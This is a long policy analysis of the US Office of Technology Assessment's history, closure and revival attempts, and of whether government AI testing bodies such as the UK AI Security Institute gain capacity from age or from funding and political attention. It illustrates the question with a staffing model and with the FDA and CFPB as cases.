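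In 1980, according to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, Congress was considering a law to make manufacturers put chemical markers in explosives so that police could trace a bomb. Manufacturers said the markers were expensive and useless. OTA found that the markers could help the police, but that there were real doubts about their safety and about the cost of a tracing system. Congress decided against the requirement, as the manufacturers wanted, but it had OTA's independent assessment to consider as well as their claims.

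In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use lie detectors more widely to find officials who leaked secrets. OTA concluded that the machines could detect stress but could not reliably show whether lying had caused it. Congress then temporarily halted the expansion.

### Sixteen years to win trust

OTA's early conduct left it open to criticism. Senator Edward Kennedy, the first chair of OTA's board, proposed the office's first study, on generic drugs, to help his own subcommittee settle a dispute. The board approved it without waiting for advice from the council of outside experts that the law had set up. The council's chair, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975 after the board had sidelined the council. Two years later Kennedy was accused of trying to make a long-time assistant the office's director, and the assistant withdrew.

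The next director, a former governor of Delaware, wanted more independence and drew up his own list of subjects to study. This annoyed the board, and he lasted barely a year. When the physicist John Gibbons took over in 1979, many insiders thought he was the office's last chance. That year Jim Sasser, the Democratic senator in charge of its funding, passed on his colleagues' complaint that its studies were mediocre and ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust".

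Gibbons ended the cost overruns, surveyed committees every year about what they needed, and returned the office to answering their requests. His changes did not end accusations of bias. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality control but called for a thorough review for possible bias. It objected most to a study critical of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, which opponents called "Star Wars". The administration also accused the office of exposing defence secrets, a charge that Kunkle says did not hold up. Afterwards Gibbons mostly kept the office away from such disputes.

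By the early 1990s OTA had a very good reputation. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half of those who answered called it very useful and nobody called it "not useful", though staff who had used the office were probably more likely to answer. In 1993 a study by the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two think tanks with different politics, found that members of both parties considered it highly credible. Building that reputation took about 16 years from the office's opening in 1974, 11 of them under Gibbons's reforms. Congress closed the office in 1995.

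### The vote and the arguments behind it

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections on a promise to shrink the federal government, and their leaders soon announced that they wanted to abolish OTA. Amo Houghton, a Republican who admired the office, proposed moving most of its analysts and money to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers questions from members of Congress. His plan would have cut the budget from $22 million to $15 million. According to CRS's history, the amendment failed, but the Senate Appropriations Committee, which had to respond to the bill, reported in 1995 that the House had adopted the amendment.

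The Senate committee rejected the transfer because it thought a merger would harm CRS. The final law provided $3.6 million to close the office and did not transfer its work elsewhere. President Clinton vetoed the bill when Congress first passed it, but only because he thought Congress should not fund itself before the rest of the government. The same text then became law.

Cost was the weakest of the arguments for closure. OTA took less than 1% of Congress's own budget, according to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), a newspaper article calling for its return. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, called the closure "legislative rightsizing". Cutting one of its own agencies may have made it easier for Congress to cut others, but that argument is about appearances and would have applied to any small office.

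Packard argued mainly that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere. He said that CRS had a science division and that Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), also had scientific expertise. He granted that OTA had "done a good job". Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's board, replied that only 4% of GAO's staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering, compared with 58% of OTA's. The National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science, normally recommend a single course of action, whereas many members of Congress wanted a neutral account of their options.

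Kunkle, writing just before the closure, thought the office had made itself vulnerable to this charge. By avoiding controversy to win trust, it had come to look more like CRS. If it had taken bolder positions, it would have looked less like CRS but lost its Republican supporters.

The complaint that OTA was slow had more substance. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA's defenders pointed out that its staff also gave briefings, testified and wrote short memoranda while a study was under way. The National Academies, the suggested replacement, were no quicker. Peter Blair, a senior official there, testified in 2006 that the Academies' studies took 18 months on average, and that arranging the contract often added six to nine months.

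Against the charge of bias, the office's defenders could point to its evenly divided board and to three reviewers who had commended the missile study. The Heritage Foundation answered that those reviewers were themselves unsympathetic to missile defence. Republicans also had a fair complaint about how the office chose its subjects. Committee chairs requested the studies, and until 1995 every House committee chair during OTA's existence had been a Democrat. Even if a study was accurate, Republicans could reasonably wonder which questions had not been asked.

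None of these objections was new in 1995. During the 1972 debate H.R. Gross, an Iowa Republican, had called the office "one more boondoggling board" and wanted to give the work to the auditors. Sasser had heard the complaint about duplication in 1979. OTA survived these objections for two decades under Democratic House majorities and closed in the first year of a Republican one, so the change of majority explains the timing better than any fault in its work. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked there, gave a similar explanation a week after Congress cut the office from its budget, writing that the small office "got lost in the dust of the political stampede".

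### What replaced it

When OTA closed, Congress lost a team that could study a question before it became urgent. After letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001, lawmakers at a hearing cited a 1993 report in which OTA had warned that 100 kilograms of anthrax released over Washington in the right weather could kill up to three million people. The report was still useful, but OTA no longer existed to update it.

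After OTA closed, the National Academies filled the gap only briefly. Congress requested about 22 studies from them in 1995–1996 and 59 in the next two years, but requests had fallen back to the earlier level by 2001–2002. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) broke up its science division in 1999 and spread most of the division's specialists among other teams. CRS managers thought this improved their work, but Blair, who wrote a book about OTA, thought it diluted the service's knowledge of science policy.

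GAO eventually took over OTA's main task, assessing technology for Congress. In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed, GAO published a study of fingerprint, face and similar checks at the border. It published 16 assessments from 2002 to 2019, fewer than one a year, with none from 2006 to 2009 or from 2012 to 2014.

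GAO began producing technology assessments faster after January 2019, when it announced a group called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. GAO planned to expand the group from 49 people to 70 by the end of that fiscal year, and later to between 100 and 140, depending on demand from Congress. By September 2025 GAO counted close to 40 assessments since 2019, or about six a year. It also publishes two-page explainers, including one on AI agents.

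| | OTA, 1974–1995 | GAO, 2002–2019 | GAO, 2019 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | About 750 publications of all kinds | 16 technology assessments | Close to 40 technology assessments |
| Yearly average | About 35 | Fewer than 1 | About 6 |
| Staff | Up to 143 employees from 1985 | Part of a wider technical team | 49 at the start, with a plan for 100 to 140 |

The comparison favours OTA, because its 750 publications include background papers and workshop proceedings, while GAO's figures leave out its short explainers. GAO's science team also audits federal programmes. Even so, GAO took more than two decades to build a team that OTA's supporters might recognise as a partial replacement.

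GAO's science team is a small part of the agency, which protects it from a separate vote on its existence, but cuts to GAO would affect it too. In 2025 a House bill proposed to cut GAO's budget by 49%. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that this would mean 63% fewer staff and less investment in science and technology. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reports that the bill for fiscal 2027 would instead give GAO nearly 6% more than in 2026.

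### Thirty years of attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so reopening it would require little more than an appropriation. Its supporters have asked for one many times.

| Year | Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 and 2003 | House bills for $20 million a year, with 87 and then 65 co-sponsors | Both stopped in committee |
| 2007 | Senate energy bill with $25 million a year | Stopped in committee |
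| 2011 and 2014 | Amendments for $2.5 million | The House rejected them |
| 2016 | Amendment for $2.5 million | The House rejected it, 179 to 223 |
| 2017 and 2018 | Two more amendments | The House rejected them |
| 2019 | $6 million in the House's own spending bill | The final law left it out |
| 2019, 2022 and 2023 | Bills to reform and rename the office, with 51, 31 and 11 House co-sponsors | None advanced |
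| 2025 | Request from 34 House Democrats for $6 million | Congress did not reopen the office |
| October 2026 | New bill to reform and rename the office | Pending, with no money attached |

Under the spending rules, sponsors of the 2010s amendments to fund OTA had to cut other spending, and they chose funds for building and repairing the Capitol complex. This made the amendments harder to pass, because a member who liked the idea of OTA could still vote against them to protect the repairs.

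The attempt in 2019 came closest. The Democratic-controlled House approved the $6 million, but Duffany reports that the Republican-controlled Senate removed it. Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025) recalled that failure when they asked for the same sum again to begin rebuilding the office.

GAO's growing science team also made a separate office harder to justify. In 2007 a Senate committee decided against one because of the cost and recommended four posts at GAO instead. When Congress commissioned an outside study of its scientific advice in 2018, the reviewers assumed Congress had already chosen GAO and did not assess whether to reopen OTA. The fall in co-sponsors from 87 to 11 fits that explanation, although members may also have stopped signing bills that never advanced.

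The bill of 29 October 2026 addresses several of the old criticisms. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, the new office would have to answer requests for technical help within 14 days. Its board would have to balance formal assessments between the two parties' requests as far as practicable, and the director would publish a yearly count. Any member could ask for help without the board's approval. Ordinary members had little reason to defend OTA because it served committees.

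But quick answers bring back the problem Kunkle described. In December 1994 Walker said OTA could survive only if its studies became shorter, and Kunkle replied that an office doing short studies would have no reason to be separate from CRS. The bill keeps the longer assessments, but staff who answer requests within 14 days will have less time for them. The bill would also let the office borrow scientists for up to one year, but at OTA's old pace they would leave before an assessment was finished.

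FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* notes that the bill had only about two months to pass. Its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both the House and Senate for the first time since 2022. They will also have a Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who wants to put the US centre into law as well. President Trump could still veto the spending bill containing the office's funding.

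### Two lessons from the closure

Supporters of OTA conclude that Congress gave up a cheap and useful office. There is good evidence that it was useful. Both parties rated it highly shortly before it closed, the man who managed its closure praised its work, and its replacement took decades to build. It is also fair to call it cheap. The $6 million that supporters ask for is what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Without its own experts, Congress learns about AI partly from company briefings.

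It is harder to show that Congress made worse laws as a result, because nobody can know what it would have done after 1995 with the office open. Some experts cited by CRS think Congress already gets plenty of advice and that the real shortage is of staff with time to read it. Committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. A new office would help less if nobody on the committees had time to use its reports.

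Sceptics conclude instead that a revived office would end the same way. Michael McCord, one of the reviewers Congress commissioned in 2018, told lawmakers he did not think reopening OTA was a terrible idea. But Congress had declined to do so for 25 years, and he questioned whether there was enough support to "sustain it".

The Administrative Conference of the United States, another small agency, provides some evidence against him. Congress also stopped funding the conference, which advises on how federal agencies should work, in 1995. It restarted the conference in 2009 with $1.5 million and was giving it $3.1 million ten years later, so a revived body can last. But the conference's subject is much less contentious than missile defence or AI, so it is weak evidence about an office that would have to tell members of Congress things they did not want to hear.

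A revived office would therefore be safest if it had Republican sponsors from the start. In 2019, 50 of the 51 House co-sponsors were Democrats, as was everyone in the two later groups of 31 and 11. If a Democratic majority reopens the office in 2027 without Republican support, the next Republican majority will have the same reason to distrust it as in 1995. The bill's rule on balancing requests would help, as would a modest budget that grows only as members of both parties use the office.

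### How far the comparison with AI testing bodies goes

OTA was about the size of the UK institute's technical staff, and both had to judge claims from people with money at stake. Like the first British testers, OTA relied on outsiders for much of its expertise. But the 1972 law barred it from operating laboratories or test facilities, so it could only assess other people's evidence. A modern version could explain to Congress which questions a developer's safety report leaves unanswered, but it would need the US centre, the UK institute or private testers to check the results by running the model.

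OTA's slow method would be a poor fit for AI. The UK institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that continues, it would grow about 14-fold during an 18-month assessment (18 ÷ 4.7 = 3.8 doublings), and a report on what models can do would be out of date when it appeared. Questions such as who should be liable for an AI agent's actions, or how to license testers, change more slowly, so an 18-month assessment of them could still be worthwhile.

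In some ways OTA was in a stronger position than the US centre. Federal agencies had to give it information on request, and its board could issue subpoenas by majority vote, whereas the centre relies on developers' agreement. It also answered to both parties, so no single official could have dismissed its director in the first week or moved its senior staff to another building.

OTA was weaker than the US centre in one respect, because it served only Congress. When Congress turned against it, no department, company or foreign partner needed it enough to fight for it. The US centre has defenders that OTA lacked, because it tests models for other agencies and works with the British. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in January 2026 that putting the centre into law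 was an important part of the administration's AI agenda.

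## Does capacity grow with time, or with money and political attention?

Some governments can test AI models better than others, and there are two competing explanations for this. One is that capacity depends mostly on the age of the testing body, because staff learn from each round of tests, tools accumulate and developers come to trust the testers. The other is that capacity depends mostly on this year's budget and the interest of the people in charge, and past effort counts for little.

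The UK institute's early years don't show whether capacity grows with time or with money and political attention, because the institute had a growing budget and the prime minister's strong support as it got started. A better test is whether capacity keeps growing in a body that gets older without gaining money or support.

| Event | If capacity grows with time | If capacity follows money and attention |
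|---|---|---|
| Another quiet year on a flat budget | More technical staff or harder tests | No gain |
| An election that brings in a less interested leader | Growth slows but continues | Staff, access or publication falls within about a year |
| A serious incident | The body responds at once with what it already has | Money arrives, staff numbers rise later, and both fall when interest fades |

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment after 21 years of work, so age alone does not protect a body. A more moderate version of the time explanation is still plausible, in which a testing body keeps most of what it has built through an ordinary setback and recovers quickly afterwards.

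### A simple model of staff numbers

Suppose a body hires 36 technical staff a year, and staff leave at a rate of 20% a year. If S is the number of staff and t is the time in years, the number changes at the rate

dS/dt = 36 − 0.2 × S

Hiring adds the same number of people whatever the body's size, but departures increase as it grows. Growth stops when the two are equal, at 36 ÷ 0.2 = 180 people. For a body that starts with nobody, the solution is

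S(t) = 180 × (1 − e^(−0.2t))

After three years, the body has 180 × (1 − e^(−0.6)), or about 81 people. If the government then freezes hiring for a year, departures reduce the staff to 81 × e^(−0.2), or about 66. When hiring resumes, the body is 114 people short of its ceiling of 180. It returns to 81 when that gap has shrunk to 99, which takes ln(114 ÷ 99) ÷ 0.2 = 0.7 years, or about eight months.

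| Point in time | Technical staff |
|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 33 |
| End of year 2 | 59 |
| End of year 3 | 81 |
| End of year 4, with normal hiring | 99 |
| End of year 4, after a one-year freeze | 66 |
| End of year 4, after a year of double hiring | 132 |
| Ceiling at 36 hires a year | 180 |

The freeze lasts eight months, but the body doesn't get back to 81 people until 20 months after the freeze began. With normal hiring, it would have had about 110 by then.

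A year of double hiring leaves the body with 33 more people than it would otherwise have had. If hiring then returns to normal, half of the extra people will have left after about three and a half years (ln 2 ÷ 0.2), because they leave at the same rate as everyone else. In this model, a burst of money after a scare therefore helps for several years but doesn't raise the limit on the body's size, which depends on how many people it can afford to hire every year. With steady funding, the body gets closer to that limit over time.

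The results depend on when in the year people join and leave. If each year's 36 recruits all arrived on the last day, the body would have 88 people after three years instead of 81. The departure rate matters more, since at 10% a year the ceiling would be 360 people.

Headcount is also a poor measure of skill. In the model, employees' average time at the body rises from about 1.4 years at the end of year three to about 2.4 years after the freeze. Their combined service rises from about 110 years to 156, even though 15 people have left. Hogarth used total years of experience as a measure for the British taskforce, and on a similar measure the body would seem to have improved during the freeze.

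That improvement disappears if the most experienced people leave first. They may, since companies want them most. About 22 of the 81 people would have joined in the first year. If all 15 people who left during the freeze came from this group, the body would lose two-thirds of its founding staff, who know best why the tests work as they do. The model also doesn't account for the tests going out of date during a freeze.

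### Built-in departures at the UK institute

The UK institute hired some of its specialists for fixed periods, so it can expect departures that the model's steady 20% doesn't capture. British civil servants normally have to win their jobs in open competition. DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024*, the science ministry's reply to an information request, says that many of the ministry's recent hires without such a competition were technical staff for the institute, some on short-term appointments.

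The Civil Service Commission (2024), which regulates recruitment to the civil service, told departments in a letter that they could initially approve such exceptions for up to two years below the most senior grades. Senior posts need the Commission's own approval. The Civil Service Commission (2025) lists the institute's Head of Testing among the senior posts it has approved, for 24 months from about April 2025. The appointment will end in spring 2027 unless the ministry extends it or makes it permanent.

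If all 36 recruits a year in the model served a two-year fixed term and then left, the body would never have more than 72 people, less than half of the 180 it could reach if 20% of staff left each year. It is unclear how many of the institute's staff are on fixed terms or how many get extensions. If many are on fixed terms and few get extensions, the institute has to keep recruiting quickly just to avoid shrinking.

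The institute's capacity to hire quickly did grow with time. AI companies typically take a week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission at first let the institute use its faster route, Class Approvals, for only a small number of hires. It raised the limit as the institute's reporting improved, and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations. The institute had to earn the Commission's trust, and a larger budget could not have replaced that.

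The ministry justified the exceptions partly by saying that the team had to work fast to meet "an urgent strategic goal". The law allows exceptions only where the needs of the civil service justify them, or for government employment schemes. The urgency argument may weaken as the institute gets older, and a government that cared less about AI would find it harder to make.

The model also helps in judging whether the institute's growth has slowed. If 20% of technical staff left each year, growing from about 30 to about 90 between May 2024 and August 2025 would have required around 60 hires a year. Hiring at that rate would have brought the total to about 113 by the end of March 2026. DSIT (2026), the science ministry's annual report for the year to that date, gives the number as "over a 100", so growth may not have slowed.

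### What one more year bought each body

The period from late 2024 to late 2026 provides the best test so far of whether capacity grows with time or with money and political attention, because all three bodies aged by the same two years while their funding and political support changed in different ways.

| Body | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Late 2025 to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Technical staff reached about 90; models tested rose from 16 to more than 30; multi-year budget | Technical staff passed 100; harder tests of hacking and persuasion; £120 million more; early access interrupted for 17 days |
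| US centre | New name and mission; a comparison of American and Chinese models; same $10 million appropriation | Tests of new Chinese models; a chemistry test with Scale AI; two directors gone; little published on American models; same $10 million appropriation |
| EU AI Office | Whole Office grew from about 85 to more than 125 staff; rules for developers; no published test | More than 140 staff; binding powers; first formal requests for information; no published test |

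Britain's capacity grew in both years. Its AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covering two years of results. A new body could not have written it, however much money it had, because the report needed tests of successive models over time. But the institute also had a multi-year budget and ministers' support, so it is hard to tell how much of its progress came from experience.

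The US centre is a cleaner test because its appropriation did not change. If capacity depended only on money, the centre's output should have stayed about the same. But it published a new kind of chemistry test and assessed Kimi K3 within a week of the model's release, which is modest evidence that its staff and partners were improving. Its number of technical staff isn't public, though, and it may have moved people from other work.

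The American record also shows that money and attention don't always increase together. Attention led to a larger budget for the UK institute in October. White House officials took much more interest in the American centre in 2026, but it received no extra money and was probably able to publish less.

The EU AI Office's largest gain in either 2025 or 2026 was its legal powers, which came with time only in the sense that a law passed in 2024 had fixed the date, and not through learning. The Office added about 40 staff in 2025 and about 15 in 2026, so its growth slowed just as its duties increased. Neither the passage of time nor money and political attention would predict that slowdown, and the Commission's slow recruitment is a better explanation.

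### Two older regulators

AI testing bodies are too young to show how capacity changes over decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decided whether new medicines may go on sale since 1938. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay it a fee with each application. The FDA could spend the money only on reviewing drugs, and planned to hire about 600 more reviewers and support staff within five years. In return, it promised to meet deadlines, such as completing 90% of standard reviews within 12 months by 1997.

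A 1992 law let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to fund its reviews. The number of staff reviewing drugs rose by roughly three-quarters in the law's first eight years. GAO (2002), in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities*, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Fifty years of experience before the law had not made reviews that quick, which is good evidence that money matters.

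But review times were already falling before the fees. An earlier GAO report, *FDA Drug Approval* (1995), found that applications submitted in 1987 took 33 months on average and those submitted in 1992 took 19. The two GAO studies measured time differently, so their figures can't be combined into one series. Even so, the 1992 law can't have caused all of the improvement.

*Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) compares review times for new drugs with the size of the FDA's staff over more than two decades, to try to separate the effect of staff from the effect of the law. Each additional 100 staff was associated with reviews about three months shorter. Staff size mattered more than the law, and it made no difference whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. This was not an experiment, so another change at the FDA could explain part of the association.

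Faster reviews had drawbacks. GAO reported that the FDA's other work received a smaller share of its money and staff, and that reviewers left more often than people in similar jobs elsewhere in government. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from about 3.1% before the law to about 3.5% after it, though the difference is small enough to be chance. An AI testing body that promised companies a fast answer could also face pressure to skip deeper tests.

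The fees also turned brief political interest into lasting income. Congress must renew them every five years and always has, partly because drug companies want quick decisions and lobby for renewal. AI developers have less reason to pay for testing, since in Britain and the United States they can usually release a model without it.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, grew much faster than any of the AI bodies has, because Congress gave it powers, a reliable income and experienced staff at the same time. Congress created it in July 2010, after the financial crisis, to police loans, credit cards and similar products. It opened a year later with some staff from existing bank regulators. In July 2012 it announced its first public enforcement action, which made the bank Capital One refund about $140 million to customers. By that autumn it had nearly 1,000 employees.

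The bureau's income comes from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, so Congress doesn't vote on it each year. This did not protect the bureau from a president who opposed its work. A hiring freeze in Trump's first term cut its staff by more than a tenth. In February 2025, when it had about 1,700 employees, its acting director told them to stop almost all work. Two months later its leaders tried to dismiss about 1,500 of them, but a court blocked the dismissals. That July, Congress lowered the cap on its funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses.

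The staff model doesn't capture the effect of the order to stop work. A hiring freeze shrinks a body over years, but a leader can stop its work in a day while almost everyone remains on the payroll. The bureau still had most of its capacity on paper but was using very little of it. A later leader could have restarted the work quickly, as long as the staff had stayed.

### What happens to skill when leaders change

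A change of government can harm public services even when budgets stay the same. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares Brazilian municipalities where the ruling party narrowly lost a mayoral election with others where it narrowly won. Very close results are largely a matter of luck, so the two groups should be alike in other ways, and later differences between them probably come from the change of party.

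In the municipalities where a new party took over, pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. The new administrations also replaced far more of the staff in the schools they ran. Schools in the same municipalities that the mayors did not control showed no such fall, so staff replacement is a more convincing cause than other changes after the election.

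The British institute's testers kept their jobs when the government changed in July 2024 because they are civil servants. The study therefore suggests that the election should have done little harm, and the institute did keep growing. But the new government also supported the institute. Britain has not had an election won by a party that wanted to close it, which would be a much harder test.

American civil servants can also stay when the president changes, but some choose to leave. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, examined personnel records of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. Senior career officials left more often after presidential elections, particularly at the start of a term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. There was weaker evidence that some lower-level managers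 may have stayed longer in the hope of filling the vacancies.

The US centre probably fits that pattern, but the Associated Press reported its departures without saying how many there were, so outsiders can't tell whether more senior people left than usual.

Agencies also don't always do the work on AI that presidents order. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked whether agencies had carried out two executive orders on AI, from 2019 and 2020, and a 2020 law on its use in government. They could verify that agencies had met fewer than 40% of the 45 legal requirements. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had not published a required list of their uses of AI, including some that were known to use it.

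The study relied on public information, so it would have missed work that agencies did without announcing it. The missing lists are better evidence, because agencies were required to publish them. The two presidents in office during the period came from different parties, and both called AI a priority. Their attention was not enough without officials who had the time and knowledge to follow the orders, which counts against the idea that political attention directly produces capacity.

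### Britain in November 2026

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the *Financial Times*, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. He told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to give the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. By the end of November he was warning that AI was near a tipping point.

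The order of events makes Britain a useful test, because his attention rose within a few months, when the UK institute was already three years old.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on the institute's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked companies to withhold new models from the institute | Early access interrupted |
| 11 October | Press reports that access is back | Early access restored |
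| 28 October | Budget | £120 million more |
| 26 November | Cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions | None |
| 30 November | Publication of the institute's letter; Burnham's evidence to MPs | New tasks, without new money or powers |

The September interruption is the clearest case of capacity depending on politics. The White House wanted American agencies to finish their own reviews first, and access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The request may also explain the earlier report that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1. The institute had the same staff, tools and experience throughout, but could do little with them on the newest models until access returned.

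The institute regained access through talks. On 12 October Narayan said that it was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The institute's record of testing 30 or more models may have helped the government argue its case, since American officials had worked with its testers since 2024. There is no public account of the talks, so this is a guess.

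The Budget funded the institute a month before the cyberattack and the letter, so neither can have caused the funding. The summer's hacking incidents are a more likely cause. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan dated 4 September, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked what the Hugging Face attack meant for Britain and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. The trade association techUK had also asked for more money for the institute, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

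The £120 million was a little under a third of the AI security money on techUK's list. Most of the rest went to a biosecurity programme, a "cyber shield" and a new centre for finding weaknesses in computer systems. Political attention to AI therefore created several new bodies and programmes, which may compete with the institute for engineers.

The institute will need time to turn the money into capacity. If it has about 110 technical staff, hires 60 a year and loses 20% a year, it will need about 18 months to add another 50. The hiring funded by the October money would then finish in spring 2028, long after the events that prompted the funding. The institute could buy tokens and pay outside researchers much sooner.

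The attack came on Thursday 26 November, and the ministry took its online benefits and pensions services down as a precaution. Burnham told MPs the following Monday that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, points out that Burnham later said in the same answer that the government was "confirming" this, while Downing Street said only that the evidence "suggested" it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns against treating this as a completed forensic finding.

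The attack did a lot to get ministers' attention, but it was poor evidence about frontier models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had said that the recent wave of AI-assisted attacks used known weaknesses and gave attackers no new abilities. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

By contrast, De Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell based the institute's letter on three years of research into models' abilities, behaviour and safeguards, according to the Russian business site Inc. Russia. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces the prime minister's warning to the institute's measurements of hacking ability. In February, nine months before he spoke, the institute had revised its estimate of the doubling time to under five months. The finding was available throughout his time in office, but he did not act on it until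 November.

This is good evidence that political attention drew on capacity Britain already had. At the British and American pace, a government that started building a testing body on the day of the attack would have needed about 13 months to publish its first test. Burnham had expert advice within three days. He also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, but without that advice he would have had no independent check on what they told him.

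After three years of testing, the institute still relied on companies for much of the letter's evidence about AI doing AI research. The letter cited Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research tasks in August, and OpenAI's figure that each of its researchers directs AI agents doing almost six working days' worth of work every day. The directors acknowledged that these were largely internal estimates, and that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress. The institute can test a model's hacking skill itself, but it has to rely on developers for information about how they use models internally.

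Political attention did somewhat improve the government's ability to act on findings. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham, a review of cyber defences in every department and a plan to make AI the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The committee gives the institute's results a regular route to ministers who can act on them. It could lose most of its value if a prime minister stopped holding meetings, so it is a much less durable gain than trained staff.

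None of the measures gave the institute legal powers. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations. Seven weeks earlier, the AI Security Institute had written in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". The commitments that the committee chair asked about therefore remained voluntary after the attack.

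The institute also received more work immediately. It has to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, evaluate models for companies that accept the offer, and share its expertise with other countries. Two weeks before the announcement, Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned against overstretching the technical staff, whom they call the institute's most critical asset. If ten of 110 technical staff moved to standards and diplomacy, the institute would lose 9% of its testers until that work ended. Replacing them at 60 hires a year would take about two months.
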